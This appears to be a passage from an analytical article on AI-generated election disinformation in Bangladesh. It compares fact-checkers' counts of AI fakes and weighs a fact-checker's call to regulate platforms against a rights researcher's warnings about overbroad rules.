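According to Raso's *The rise of AI, familiar faces in disinformation headlines*, nine fact-checking organisations covering Bangladesh, including FactWatch, checked 4,131 distinct false claims in 2025, and 417 of them (about one in ten) involved AI. Digitally Right, a digital-rights research organisation, counted only 40 to 50 institutional fact-checkers in a country of more than 170 million people. At Full Fact in Britain, AI-generated content accounted for nearly a quarter of all checks by October 2026, according to its *What’s the harm?* (2026).

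FactWatch's own election figure falls between the Bangladeshi and British ones. Its research coordinator, Zulker Naeen, analysed 94 false claims that FactWatch checked between 11 December 2025 and 17 February 2026. In Dhaka Tribune's *How disinformation engineered Bangladesh’s electoral narrative* (2026), Naeen classed 16% of them, or about 15, as AI-generated. Another 24% used old or out-of-context material, and 31% had no source material. FactWatch's older methods were therefore still useful for much of its work.

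Global Voices reported a much higher figure of 72 AI cases for roughly the same period. The two figures measure different things, because the Global Voices count came from a review of fact-checks and included photo cards edited with AI, whereas Naeen put fake photo cards in a separate category.

### Rahman on AI and the election

Rahman has said fairly little about AI in public. His known comments come from three news reports from August to December 2025, all about the coming election. There is no comparable statement from 2026.

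In August 2025, Rahman told Dhaka Stream that over the previous six months, fake videos had become harder to identify without fact-checking tools. A video from that November supports his claim. It showed a fictitious officer of the Rapid Action Battalion, an elite police force, claiming to have evidence that the BNP and Shibir had planted bombs to discredit the Awami League. The only visible clue that it was fake was a brief fade-out, according to The Business Standard's *Is Bangladesh prepared for AI-generated info wars in upcoming elections?*

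Rahman also predicted "massive disinformation" funded by political money. He thought there had been little in 2024 because that election was uncontested. He was right about the volume, as fact-checkers covered 408 political falsehoods in December 2025, compared with around 200 in an average month that year. It is harder to establish whether political money funded them. Raso names Hadi's killing and Khaleda Zia's illness and death as the top causes of the December surge, and both would have produced rumours without payment.

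The Election Commission had just formed a committee on disinformation, and Rahman thought it sent a good message but would work too slowly. He said an official body would need three or four days to debunk a post, long enough for it to "sow chaos across the country". He estimated that the commission could debunk perhaps 20% to 30% of such posts at best by checking manually, but did not explain where that figure came from. His point about speed is more persuasive, since the Kayem picture began circulating on 14 December, according to Global Voices, and FactWatch's finding was in the news the next day.

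He suggested that social media companies should have representatives in Bangladesh and that campaigns should teach rural people about false content. He said the best approach was for parties to stop their own members spreading it, though they rarely did so consistently. The many unofficial supporters who campaign for or against candidates would still be "hard to tackle", he said.

Rahman was gloomier in his interview with The Business Standard. He expected AI to reduce turnout, though he gave no evidence for this, and to influence how people voted, often without their noticing. He described the situation as becoming "dystopian" and argued that voters could not make informed decisions if they had no way to check what they saw. Even people with the tools, he said, were struggling.

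He also said that people almost always use AI in elections to manipulate, fabricate or mislead. But Qadaruddin Shishir, another Bangladeshi fact-checker, told Dhaka Tribune that positive AI campaign videos could be acceptable if they carried a disclaimer. Shishir's distinction is useful because a labelled cartoon of a candidate deceives nobody, but it would not excuse most of the June videos, which relied on viewers believing the voters were real.

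### Who should control the platforms?

Rahman made his clearest policy argument on 2 November 2025, when Digitally Right presented a study of election disinformation in Dhaka. DigiBangla Tech's *Disinformation Dilemma* (2025), which spells his name "Suman", quotes him as saying that platforms like Facebook and YouTube must be accountable. He wanted the government to talk to them and "bring them under regulatory oversight". But he said the interim government lacked the leverage to do this because the previous administration had misused its authority.

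Meta had been paying FactWatch to check Facebook posts since 2021, so Rahman was calling for tighter control of one of FactWatch's own funders. Neither YouTube nor X had a similar fact-checking programme in 2024, according to Global Voices' *How online disinformation fuels religious, ethnic and sociopolitical tensions* (2024). A FactWatch verdict could therefore limit a video's spread on Facebook but not on YouTube.

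Titir Abdullah, Digitally Right's head of research, warned at the same event about new rules the authorities were rushing to draft before the election. She said that many lacked clear definitions or safeguards against misuse, and that governments had often used such laws to suppress legitimate criticism. She wanted a human rights assessment and consultation with the people affected before the rules became law.

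Abdullah's warning is a serious objection to Rahman's proposal, though she was not answering him directly. He did not specify what powers a regulator should have. A duty to label AI videos or keep staff in the country would give officials little control over speech, but a power to order posts removed would give them a lot. Rahman himself said that the last government had abused its authority over platforms, so his proposal needs the safeguards Abdullah asked for.

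Bangladesh's election law, the Representation of the People Order, prohibited using AI to mislead voters, but Prothom Alo's *AI-generated videos spread disinformation online, authorities yet to act* found such campaigning "continuing unhindered". One AI video drew about 55,000 reactions and more than 21,000 shares.

The platforms' own labels were no more reliable. In another Dismislab study, Islam examined 50 AI videos on TikTok and found no AI disclaimer on any of them. On Facebook, where 21 pages had posted 576 AI videos, the "AI info" label appeared only in the main app, not on a computer or in Facebook Lite, a smaller version of the app. Fixing that would be a modest form of the accountability Rahman wanted and would not require the government to decide which posts are true.
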